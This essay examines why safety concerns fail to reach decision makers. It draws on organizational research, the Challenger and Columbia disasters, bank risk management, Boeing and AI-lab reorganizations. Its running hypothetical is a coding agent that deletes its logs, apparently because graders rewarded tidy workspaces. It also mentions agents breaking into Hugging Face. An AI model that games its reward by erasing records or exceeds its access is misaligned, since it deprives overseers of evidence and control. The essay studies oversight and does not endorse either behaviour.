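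In 1974, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts ran three laboratory experiments in which participants played members of an organization and chose which information to pass up, down or sideways. The researchers varied how much the participants trusted the recipient. People tended to send good news upward and hold back bad news, and distrust made them hold back more. Because the researchers controlled the level of trust, the experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than Read's survey, although the participants had no careers at stake.

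For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from finance, consulting and other industries, recruited from part-time MBA classes. Of the 40, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an important issue with someone above them. One man at a non-profit said that he and his colleagues usually didn't tell the project directors when they saw gaps in the research.

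The most commonly mentioned fear, at 30%, was being seen as a troublemaker or complainer. People also feared damaging a relationship (27.5%) and losing their job or a promotion (22.5%). A quarter thought speaking up would change nothing, and a fifth didn't want to hurt somebody else, such as a boss they liked. The researchers argue that an employee with a bad label loses the trust and cooperation needed to do the job. Colleagues might also stop telling an evaluator with such a label things, which would make the next problem harder for her to notice.

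Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and felt just as uneasy about raising it. A decision maker therefore can't be reassured by a whole team's silence. The sample was small and young, and some of the issues, such as pay, have little to do with safety. Still, 35% of interviewees had kept quiet about problems with how the organization worked or performed, or ways to improve it.

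Staff also consider leaders well above their own manager when they judge the risk of speaking up. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) reports on 89 interviews in two manufacturing and two research and development units of a multinational technology company, chosen for their very different scores on a company survey about speaking up. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or pointless, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate boss.

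According to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, a summary of the study, employees mentioned futility about 1.8 times as often as fear when discussing their immediate bosses, because they expected the boss to be unable to act. With more senior leaders, fear was the bigger obstacle, and much of it came from a general deference to authority rather than anything the leader had done. If that pattern holds at an AI company, a friendly team leader may convince an evaluator that it is safe to raise a concern, but she may still doubt that anyone will act on it.

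Passing something up also takes effort. *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm* (Reitzig and Maciejovsky, 2015) examined 9,765 assessments of employees' ideas at a European consumer goods company. Middle managers decided whether to send each idea up for wider use, and they sent up fewer in business units with steeper, more top-heavy hierarchies. One extra manager at the second-highest level was associated with about 10% fewer ideas being sent up. The hierarchy made no visible difference when the same managers judged whether an idea was worth pursuing locally, a decision that didn't involve a superior.

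The data came from only three main business units, so something else that differed between them may explain the result. Reitzig and Maciejovsky also ran an experiment in which 60 students chose which of ten ideas to send to one or two superiors. Some students paid a fixed charge for every idea they sent, to represent the trouble of answering questions about it. Others paid a fine for each bad idea, to represent fear of criticism. Adding a second superior reduced the number of ideas sent by about two in the first group, but by only about 0.1 in the second.

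The researchers set the size of both payments, so they couldn't show which burden is larger in real companies, and an idea for a new packaging glue is different from a safety warning. But the result is a reason to look at what happens to managers who pass concerns on. If passing one on brings a week of follow-up questions, they will probably pass on fewer.

Summarizing a concern removes more of it, and the person summarizing may not notice. Manis and colleagues (1974) describe two earlier experiments in which people who expected to address an audience remembered, a week later, more of the points that supported that audience's position. They caution that the effect may have arisen because participants expected to use the arguments in a speaking competition. A manager preparing to brief a chief executive who wants to launch is in a rather similar position.

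Finally, the manager may believe the matter is minor, and may be right. Someone who receives 40 findings a week and forwards them all isn't doing the job. This is the hardest cause to correct, because encouraging a manager to be brave or candid won't help if he sees no reason for concern. It helps if he writes down what he left out and why, so that the evaluator can tell him when his reason is wrong.

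### Four managers and one concern

In the simplest model of a reporting line, a concern goes through four managers, each of whom independently passes it on with probability 0.8. It reaches the decision maker with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The decision maker therefore misses about three concerns in five, even though each manager passes on most of what they hear.

Managers who think alike don't filter concerns independently. Suppose half of all concerns are familiar, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, and every manager passes these on. The other half are unfamiliar, like the deleted logs, and each manager passes them on with probability 0.6. The first manager still passes on 80% overall. About 56% of all concerns now arrive, which looks like an improvement, but only 13% of the unfamiliar ones do. A company that tracked only the total could overlook the loss of unfamiliar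 concerns.

It also fails when one manager's wording affects the next manager's choice. If the concern gets milder at each step, the probabilities of passing it on might be 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and only about 17% of such concerns would arrive. The dependence could instead help if, as some economists have predicted, managers pass on more when they know that others above them will check it again, but Reitzig and Maciejovsky's company data suggest the opposite.

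### When the messenger wants a different decision

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model explains why a report can arrive and still contain little information. One person, the sender, knows something that another, the receiver, needs to make a decision. The sender can say anything without penalty, the receiver can't check it, and the two want slightly different decisions.

Suppose the true danger of a release is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The chief executive wants a level of caution equal to the danger, and her loss is the square of the gap between the two. The manager reporting to her knows the danger but wants the level of caution to be lower than that by a fixed amount b, perhaps because he has promised a launch date. She knows b.

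Exact numbers can't survive in this setting. If she took his reports at face value, a manager who saw a danger of 0.60 would report 0.55 when b is 0.05. Knowing this, she would add the 0.05 back, so he would go lower still, and soon the numbers would mean nothing. Broad categories can survive, because moving a concern to a lower category changes her response by more than the manager wants. The largest number of categories he can convey is the largest whole number N for which

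2bN(N − 1) < 1.

With b = 0.05, three categories give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so at most three are possible. In the most informative case, "minor" covers dangers from 0 to about 0.53, "moderate" runs up to about 0.87, and "severe" covers the rest. With b = 0.2, at most two categories are possible, and "minor" then covers everything up to 0.9. With b = 0.25, two categories give exactly 1, which isn't below 1, so nothing he says can inform her.

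In this model, the chief executive can't learn whether "minor" means 0.1 or 0.8, even though the manager never hides a concern and never fools her. The same limit applies when a safety team wants more caution than she does, but then "severe" is the category that covers too much. A safety lead known to oppose most launches may therefore also have trouble getting a serious warning taken seriously.

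Real managers care about their reputation for honesty, and nobody knows the value of b in an AI company. The model's most useful assumption for someone designing a reporting line is that the receiver can't check the message. If the manager has to hand over the three transcripts and the monitoring plan, the chief executive no longer has to rely on the manager's wording.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in a booster rocket that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that engineers had objected to the launch the night before and that the officials responsible for the launch had never heard about their objections.

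NASA approved launches through four levels of management.

| Level | Main people | What they knew about the objection |
|---|---|---|
| I: NASA headquarters | Jesse Moore, head of space flight | Nothing |
| II: shuttle programme, Johnson Space Center | Arnold Aldrich, programme manager | Nothing |
| III: projects at Marshall Space Flight Center | Stanley Reinartz, shuttle projects manager, and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project under him | They took part in the argument |
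| IV: contractors | Engineers and vice-presidents at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motors | They raised it, then withdrew it |

Information about the O-rings had been failing to reach senior managers long before that night. From December 1982, NASA classed the O-rings as a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after O-ring damage on an earlier flight, Mulloy placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it six times in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. The booster project also didn't classify O-ring erosion as an "anomaly", so the anomaly reporting system never sent reports of it to Aldrich's office.

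On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned that the temperature would be far below freezing overnight, with about 26°F (−3°C) forecast for the launch. They raised their concern in a 5:45 p.m. call with Marshall. Judson Lovingood, Reinartz's deputy, heard a recommendation to delay and suggested alerting Aldrich, but Reinartz heard only questions that needed looking into. Reinartz later confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Aldrich's level.

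A second call began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, who worked on the seals, explained that cold rubber is harder and would close the gap more slowly. He compared it to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. After the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), he had found jet-black grease between the rings, which showed that gas had got past the first ring. Somebody replied that a launch at 75°F had leaked soot too. When the others asked him to put numbers on his concern, he said he couldn't.

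Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the data. He later testified that he may have said that the new limit could delay the launch until April and that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of the flight. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30.

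With the line muted, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them his photographs again. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, the senior vice-president, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching. When they rejoined the call at about 11 p.m., Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

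Lund later explained why he had changed his mind, testifying that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready," whereas on earlier flights Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready. This reversed the burden of proof, which decides the outcome when evidence is weak. Doubtful data are enough reason to stop a launch if engineers must show that it is safe, but not if they must show that it is unsafe. Boisjoly could never have proved that the seals would fail, since seals had survived earlier flights.

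He could have made a stronger case, though, by including the flights without O-ring damage. The discussion centred on flights with damage, which had happened at both 53°F and 75°F and so seemed unrelated to temperature. But every launch below 65°F had shown some damage, compared with only three of the 20 warmer ones.

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Aldrich and told him that bad weather might keep the recovery ships from retrieving the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold and that the matter had been resolved. They also showed him Thiokol's signed recommendation to launch. Lucas was outside the line of approval for launches and told neither Aldrich nor Moore. The launch director, Gene Thomas, later said he would not have launched if he had known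 about the 53°F recommendation.

### Two accounts of the launch decision

The Rogers Commission treated the Challenger accident largely as a failure of communication. It criticized Marshall's managers for a tendency to "contain potentially serious problems" and resolve them internally. It also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position and recommended launching, at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It concluded that the decision makers would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts.

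The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed with much of this in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She found no evidence that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule. Over several years, engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol had seen O-ring damage, analysed it by the approved procedures, and concluded each time that the risk was acceptable. Each decision made the next one easier, a process she called the normalization of deviance. On the night before the launch, Boisjoly's warning did not meet their shared standards of evidence because it relied on observations instead of numbers.

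Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which specialization, layers of management and summaries keep senior people from understanding a risk even if nobody intends to hide it. Mulloy's testimony fits this. He called Aldrich about the recovery ships because the weather broke a written, though advisory, launch criterion. No criterion covered the joint's temperature, and he regarded that question as a Level III matter that Thiokol and Marshall had settled, so he thought there was nothing left to report.

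But custom doesn't fully explain why Reinartz chose not to tell Aldrich about the dispute. Lovingood worked in the same organization and thought Aldrich should hear about it, so telling him was a normal option. Aldrich testified that the programme's rules required managers to bring critical problems to his level and, through him, to Level I. He also complained that NASA headquarters and Marshall had reviewed the seal problem the previous summer without involving his office. Some people at headquarters therefore already knew about the general problem, which weakens the idea that the information never reached them.

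The two accounts lead to different remedies. If managers held back a warning they understood, the company needs to require them to report it. If they believed the problem was solved, they could meet that requirement by reporting, "Thiokol had a concern about the cold, which has been resolved." Lucas heard roughly that, and it didn't alarm him. Vaughan's account gives a company more reason to send up the disagreement itself, including the names of the people who still object.

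### The Columbia image requests

A piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. Engineers who watched the film the next day couldn't see whether it had done any damage, so they wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, identified three requests for images in the first six days of the flight, each to a different manager.

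Rodney Rocha, who helped lead the team assessing the damage, emailed his request to a manager in the engineering division. The Board found that because the request came through the engineering division, mission managers took it as something engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed. Another manager did contact the Defense Department, which began looking into what it could do.

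On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, heard that somebody was seeking images, but not who or why. She asked other managers whether there was a formal requirement for them and who had set it. She didn't ask the engineers assessing the damage, who could have told her why they wanted the images. None of the managers knew of a requirement, and NASA withdrew the request.

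The engineers needed images to show how bad the damage was, but to get them they first had to show that the images were necessary. The Board compared this to Challenger, where engineers had also had to prove that something was unsafe. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it to the managers. He later said he hadn't wanted to go over his superiors' heads.

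On 24 January the engineers presented their analysis to a manager, who gave Ham's team a short spoken summary. The analysis predicted no threat to the flight, but it relied on tests with much smaller pieces. The foam that hit Columbia was about 640 times as large by volume, a comparison shown near the bottom of a crowded slide. The summary left out most of this uncertainty. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing seven people.

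Pictures might not have shown the hole clearly, and a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky. The case is still useful because each handover was ordinary. Ham heard only that somebody wanted images, with no serious warning to reject, and she checked with the people she normally checked with. After the accident, NASA set up an independent technical authority to give engineers a separate reporting line. The remedies below keep the existing line and are meant to preserve more of a concern as it moves up.

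### Fewer layers

In the simple model, removing one of the four managers raises the chance that a concern reaches the decision maker from 41% to 51%. The gain may be larger if managers also pass up more concerns when they have fewer superiors above them, as Reitzig and Maciejovsky found for ideas.

Removing a layer of management gives each remaining manager more people to look after. Suppose a company has 625 evaluators and engineers below four layers of management, with five people reporting to each manager. With three layers, each manager would need eight or nine direct reports. A manager who meets each of them for an hour a week would go from five hours of meetings to more than eight, or would have to give each person less time. In a shorter meeting, the evaluator might not get around to mentioning her three odd runs.

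Removing a layer would bring no benefit if it made the remaining managers slightly busier and each passed on 74% of concerns instead of 80%, because no more concerns would then get through three layers than got through four. Cutting layers makes most sense where a manager mainly forwards reports and has few people to supervise. Even then, Challenger suggests it may not be enough. Reinartz was only one step below Aldrich and Mulloy only two, and both spoke to him the night before the launch without passing on the concern.

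### Skip-level meetings

In a skip-level meeting, a leader talks with people who report to the leader's subordinates, usually without their manager present. An evaluator can describe the deleted logs in her own words to someone closer to the decision, and the leader can compare her account with what her manager reported.

A leader who meets each of 50 people two levels down for half an hour a quarter will spend 25 hours a quarter, or about two hours a week. These meetings won't catch a problem that appears a week before launch unless a meeting happens to be due. The managers in between may also feel that their boss is checking up on them, although this seems less common than one might expect. For *Being Bypassed*, Blacher (2025) interviewed 25 first-level engineering managers at American technology organizations and found broad support for the practice, but managers who feel threatened by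 it may have been less willing to be interviewed.

The meetings can also make people more nervous. According to Psych Safety, Detert and Treviño found that employees may feel less safe where leaders rely heavily on scripted skip-level meetings, hotlines and other formal channels, because employees take these channels as a sign that ordinary speaking up is dangerous. An evaluator who sees the head of research once a quarter, in a meeting labelled as a chance to speak freely, may say that everything is fine despite having concerns.

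Nobody has established how much these meetings help. Schilpzand and colleagues (2026), in *Leadership in Layers*, reviewed research on leaders above the immediate boss and found that most of it can't separate cause from effect. Until there is better evidence, it seems sensible to have these conversations during real work. The head of research could spend an hour with the evaluators as they read transcripts, and ask them which result is hardest to explain, so that they have something to talk about other than their manager. If an evaluator raises a concern, the leader should ask her before taking it further, and then tell her what happened. Otherwise she may conclude, like a quarter of the people in the MBA interviews, that there was no point in raising it.

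### Sending the original evidence, with its author

The third remedy is to stop managers from replacing the evaluator's account with their own. She writes a half-page note and attaches the three transcripts. Each manager can add a comment, such as "I think this is minor, because the deletions look like tidying", but can't edit or remove what she wrote. The release report links to the note, and she attends the part of the release meeting that deals with it.

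Attaching the original concern to each summary addresses more of the causes than the other two remedies. The decision maker sees a manager's honest doubts alongside the concern itself. Summaries can still be short because the original is attached. A manager who wants to launch can argue for it, but he can't reduce the finding to "minor logging issue" without anyone noticing. In the Columbia case, Ham would have known who made the request and whom to call.

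Boisjoly presented his own charts and photographs to Thiokol's managers and to Level III, and his managers still overruled him. Aldrich and Moore, whose approval the launch needed, never heard him. So while it may be useful for the evaluator to explain her findings to her own department head, she also needs to be in the meeting where the decision is made.

Spending ten minutes on one concern in a meeting of 12 people takes two hours of staff time, so 20 concerns would take 40 hours. A company can't do this for every concern, so it needs a rule for which ones qualify and how many false alarms it will tolerate. The rest can stay attached to the report for anyone who wants to read them. Decision makers also need enough technical knowledge to interpret a transcript, or help from someone who has it and doesn't work for the team that wants to launch.

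Presenting a concern is also hard on the evaluator, because she has to disagree with senior people in public, which is what many employees fear most. A poor presentation could also get a valid concern dismissed. A colleague who has checked the finding can come with her. Before the meeting, someone good with data should ask what she has left out. Nobody asked Boisjoly about the undamaged flights missing from his data. For the deleted logs, that person would check whether the agent also had reasons to tidy up in the other 197 runs.

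It helps little for her to attend if she only watches. The chair should read out the summary and ask her by name whether it matches what she found and whether she still objects. Reinartz put his question to everyone on the call at once, and engineers who had argued against the launch half an hour earlier did not answer.

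## Choosing whom safety researchers report to

If the chair of a release meeting asks an evaluator whether she still objects, her answer may depend on who decides her pay. Companies can organize safety researchers' reporting lines in three ways. Embedded safety staff work inside the teams that build models and report to those teams' leaders. An independent safety function has its own managers and budget, and nobody on the teams it assesses reviews its staff's performance. Under dual reporting, a safety researcher works in a model team and takes daily direction from its leader, but a manager outside the team decides her pay and promotion.

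An evaluator may report to a head of safety who has no part in building the coding agent, but who reports to a head of research whose job is to get models finished. She is then independent of the team building the agent but not of the head of research. How independent she is depends on where her reporting line meets the model team's, because the manager at that point settles disputes between them. The lines meet at the chief executive if not lower down, so companies differ in how many managers on the safety side can support her before a dispute reaches someone responsible for both.

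### The case for each arrangement

In July 2026, OpenAI put safety and research under one leader. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, argued for the change because he wanted safety work to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He also told staff, in a memo that Zeff reported in Wired, that OpenAI was training models faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever.

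If the company learns about the deleted logs only in launch week, it may have to choose between delaying the release and accepting the risk. Two months earlier, an evaluator working in the post-training team might have noticed that graders were giving higher marks for tidy workspaces, and the team could have changed the grading instructions in an afternoon. She wouldn't have needed a veto, because her colleagues would have had no reason to refuse. Many safety problems are probably this easy to fix when someone notices them early.

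Embedding also avoids two weaknesses of central teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a central team can end up filing away warnings that nobody acts on, and the people who write its assessments aren't closest to the models.

The main argument for making safety researchers independent of the model team concerns problems that the team would rather not fix. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* summarises critics' argument that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. Suppose the embedded evaluator's boss has promised a launch date, and he also writes her appraisal and decides what she works on next. He doesn't have to threaten her, and he may sincerely believe that someone who keeps asking for delays has poor judgement. If he promotes the people whose judgement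 he trusts, after a few years the senior safety staff will be those who rarely objected, even if nobody has changed their mind.

An independent manager can reward a safety researcher for finding problems, though she may then report some that don't exist. Even under such a manager, safety staff who own shares in the company may lose money if a launch is delayed.

Dual reporting is meant to keep the embedded evaluator's knowledge while protecting her pay. It works only if the outside manager knows her work well enough to judge it. If he has never read her transcripts, he will ask the team leader how she is doing, and the team leader's opinion will still decide her pay.

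This example uses invented numbers and covers only serious problems that a team leader would rather ignore. An embedded evaluator learns of 80% of them in time and gets a change in 40% of those, while an independent one learns of 40% and gets a change in 80% of those. Each therefore gets a change in 32% of all the problems. An evaluator with dual reporting might learn of 70% and get a change in 65% of those, or about 46% of the total. But if the team leader in effect sets her pay and her success rate drops to 40%, the total falls to 28%, below either of the simpler arrangements. For problems that the team is glad to fix, the power to force a change hardly matters, and the embedded evaluator does best because she learns of the most problems.

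A company should find out whether safety concerns fail to reach decision makers mainly because safety staff hear about problems too late or because team leaders resist. OpenAI has changed its arrangements often, but its history may not answer this question.

### OpenAI's reorganizations

In 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and was folding it into its wider research (cited in Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

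The New Yorker later reported that the team had received only about 1% or 2% of the computing power, according to Tech Brew. If that is right, Superalignment had its own name and leaders but depended on others for the computing power it needed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that by August only about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, remained at the company. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" and not as a coordinated protest.

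OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the rest of the world were for AGI. It broke up in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. According to Fortune (2024), he said the team's economic research would move to OpenAI's new chief economist but didn't specify where the other staff would go.

A third team, Mission Alignment, had started that September under Joshua Achiam. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Platformer described the team's job as promoting the company's mission, so closing it may have had little effect on how OpenAI assessed models before release, though some press accounts treat the team as Superalignment's successor.

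In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and data centres, The Information reported. This change may have affected how concerns reach decision makers more than the closure of any one team did, because the safety teams no longer reported directly to the person who makes release decisions.

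In July, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff he was leaving. Chen's memo put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment and now became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese. The safety teams and at least some researchers now reported up to Glaese, who was two levels above Jain's staff.

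The last change is in dispute. When Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* described the July changes, OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, who oversaw its work on catastrophic risks. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned its subject areas to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. As of 18 August, the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its story.

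According to OpenAI, one person still sees all three areas, which helps with dangers that fall between them. But a coding agent that deletes its logs isn't clearly the responsibility of any of the three leaders, so Jain would have to notice the problem herself or assign it to somebody. According to the newspaper, the leaders are also spread across other teams, which may make it harder for an evaluator to tell whom to approach.

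No before-and-after data show which of these arrangements helped. OpenAI hasn't published how many concerns its safety staff raised in any period, or how many led to changes. The timing of the July reorganization also makes its effect hard to judge. Wired reported it on the 10th, one day before agents broke into Hugging Face, so staff had seen the early warning signs under the previous arrangement. OpenAI's caution over its Astra model in August is weak evidence for the new arrangement, because a company would probably have been more careful after an incident like that whoever managed the safety staff.

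The reorganizations also disrupted working relationships, and even a better reporting line takes time to make up for that loss. An evaluator who knew in June whom to call about a strange result may have had to find a new contact in August. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, and the *Financial Times* reported that repeated reshuffles had frustrated staff.

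### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare

Anthropic's published policies describe who decides on risk but contain little about who manages safety researchers. When Leike moved there in May 2024, TechCrunch reported that he would answer to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. That October, Anthropic made Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer, one of its two decision makers on risk. Kaplan thus had a leading role in building models, managing research on their safety, and judging whether they were safe enough.

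Some of Anthropic's safety staff worked outside research. In 2025 its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, was on the policy side of the company under another co-founder, Jack Clark, according to a Fortune article that September. Anthropic may have changed these arrangements since.

At Google DeepMind, members of the AGI safety and alignment team wrote in August 2024 that they were part of a larger organization, led by Anca Dragan, that also handled safety training for Gemini, the company's main family of models. Researchers studying future dangers therefore shared a leader with people improving the current product. In April 2025 the company described two review groups. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led a council on AGI safety that made recommendations. The chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the head of responsibility, Helen King, co-chaired the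 other, which reviewed projects against the company's principles. The description didn't cover who appraised the researchers or whether either group could protect a researcher who objected to a launch.

All three companies seem to keep most of their safety research close to model development and to add a separate review before important decisions. That may be sensible, since technical safety research needs access to models and to the people who train them. But the reviewers depend on what the researchers tell them, so a council with independent members doesn't make up for an evaluator who is afraid of her manager.

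### Risk managers in banks

Banks have faced a similar choice for longer. Traders and lenders earn bonuses on profitable deals, and risk managers are supposed to stop the deals that could ruin the bank. Bank failures are common enough for researchers to compare many firms, which nobody can yet do for AI companies.

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. Their index covered whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how experienced the board's risk committee was and how often it met.

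Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

These results are mainly evidence about the chief risk officer's standing in the company. A chief risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive is probably hard to ignore, whatever their place in the organization chart. American public companies have to disclose what their top executives earn, so outsiders could make the same comparison at an AI company after it goes public.

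A 2012 study by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity during the financial crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. For a safety team, the equivalent would be a head of safety whom only the board could dismiss.

Both studies have a problem with selection. Careful banks may both choose strong risk managers and avoid dangerous loans, so some of the effect attributed to the risk manager may come from the bank's caution. Comparing a bank with itself over time helps if its caution stays the same, but a new chief executive who dislikes risk might promote the risk officer and sell the worst assets in the same year. Conversely, a bank that plans to take more risk may hire a stronger risk manager to handle it, and the studies would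 then understate the benefit.

If strong risk managers caused the lower losses, a careless AI company could become safer by promoting its head of safety. But if caution led to both strong risk managers and lower losses, the company might still ignore its head of safety after the promotion.

An independent function might make other people less careful. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin found that large American banks tended to increase their holdings of risky new derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. They suggest that other managers watched themselves less closely once someone else was in charge of risk, and that the risk officers were also trying to raise returns. This conflicts only partly with Ellul and Yerramilli's findings, because their index measures more than whether a bank has a chief risk officer. A bank could appoint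 one but pay them modestly and leave them out of important decisions.

*Financial Risk Management: When Does Independence Fail?*, a 2009 paper by Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar, examines the conditions under which independent risk management succeeds. In two well-known cases from that period, it failed in very different ways.

The French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on unauthorized trades by Jérôme Kerviel. Its control staff worked outside the trading desk, and the bank's inspectors later counted about 75 alerts raised by his activity before January 2008. The control staff mostly followed their procedures, asked him or his colleagues for an explanation and accepted it. They were independent, but they didn't know enough about his trades to see that his explanations made no sense, and nobody had told them to investigate further.

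Lehman Brothers had the opposite problem. Its risk staff had relevant information, but the executives who wanted deals could overrule them. As Lehman expanded its property investments in 2006 and 2007, senior managers exceeded some of its formal risk limits and raised others. In 2007 they moved Madelyn Antoncic, the well-regarded chief risk officer who defended the limits, to another job. Anton Valukas, who later investigated GM, documented the treatment of the limits as examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy.

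*Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) also models a boss who chooses projects and a subordinate who carries them out. If the two want different things, the boss has to rely more on evidence, because the subordinate won't work hard on a project whose main attraction is that the boss likes it. The disadvantage is that the subordinate is less motivated. In this model, dissent is most useful when the outcome is very uncertain and evidence is valuable, which describes the release of a new AI system fairly well. The subordinate's influence comes from doing necessary work, so an embedded researcher who disagrees with her team may have more leverage than her place on the organization chart suggests, provided her boss can't easily replace her.

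### NASA's technical authority

Before the Columbia accident, NASA's safety organization was supposed to be independent, but it depended on the shuttle programme for much of its money. Its staff lacked leverage and expertise, and it couldn't do many detailed analyses of its own. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in 2003 that safety staff had to either approve the programme's analysis or try to win an argument in a meeting where the other side almost always had more information.

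The Board proposed an independent technical engineering authority. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle's cost or schedule. Only the authority could waive technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and separately verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

Those powers closely match the earlier failures. Before Challenger, the booster project had waived its own launch constraint and decided for itself what counted as an anomaly. The Board's proposal would have given both decisions to people who weren't responsible for delivering a flight.

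NASA first gave the authority to its chief engineer, who from late 2004 delegated it to senior engineers called technical warrant holders, each responsible for a system or a discipline. Under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA moved much of the authority to the engineering departments of its centres. It also set up parallel lines of authority for safety and health. A programme's chief engineer now works with the programme every day but reports to the centre's engineering leaders, and NASA funds the role separately from the programme. This arrangement is close to dual reporting and less separate than the body the Board had described.

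The arrangement was tested in June 2006, when NASA met to decide whether to launch the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned pieces of foam on the fuel tank that might break off. Griffin heard both and decided to launch, arguing that waiting would create more schedule pressure later, since NASA had to finish the International Space Station before the shuttle retired in 2010. The two men recorded their objections but didn't try to block the flight, because the crew could shelter on the station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely.

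Discovery's safe landing doesn't show that Griffin was right, because even if the chance of disaster had been as high as one in 50, the shuttle would still have had a 98% chance of coming home. The case is more useful as evidence about how concerns reach decision makers. Unlike before Challenger, two senior people with their own reporting lines put their objections to Griffin, the head of the agency, who overruled them and gave his reasons. The memory of Columbia may have helped their objections reach him as much as the new structure did.

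### Boeing's engineers and safety representatives

Boeing shows a risk of dual reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, lets some employees of aircraft makers check designs on its behalf. For decades the FAA appointed these employees itself, and they dealt directly with its engineers. Under a newer system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company chose them and its managers supervised them. Boeing decided their pay and careers, even though they were supposed to act for the FAA.

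Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The House Transportation Committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing representatives knew this, but none told the FAA.

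The Committee also published results from Boeing's 2016 survey of its representatives. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show that pressure explains the silence about the simulator session. Some representatives may have thought the problem was solved or that reporting it wasn't their job. But a company shouldn't rely on a channel for bad news when nearly three in ten respondents fear using it.

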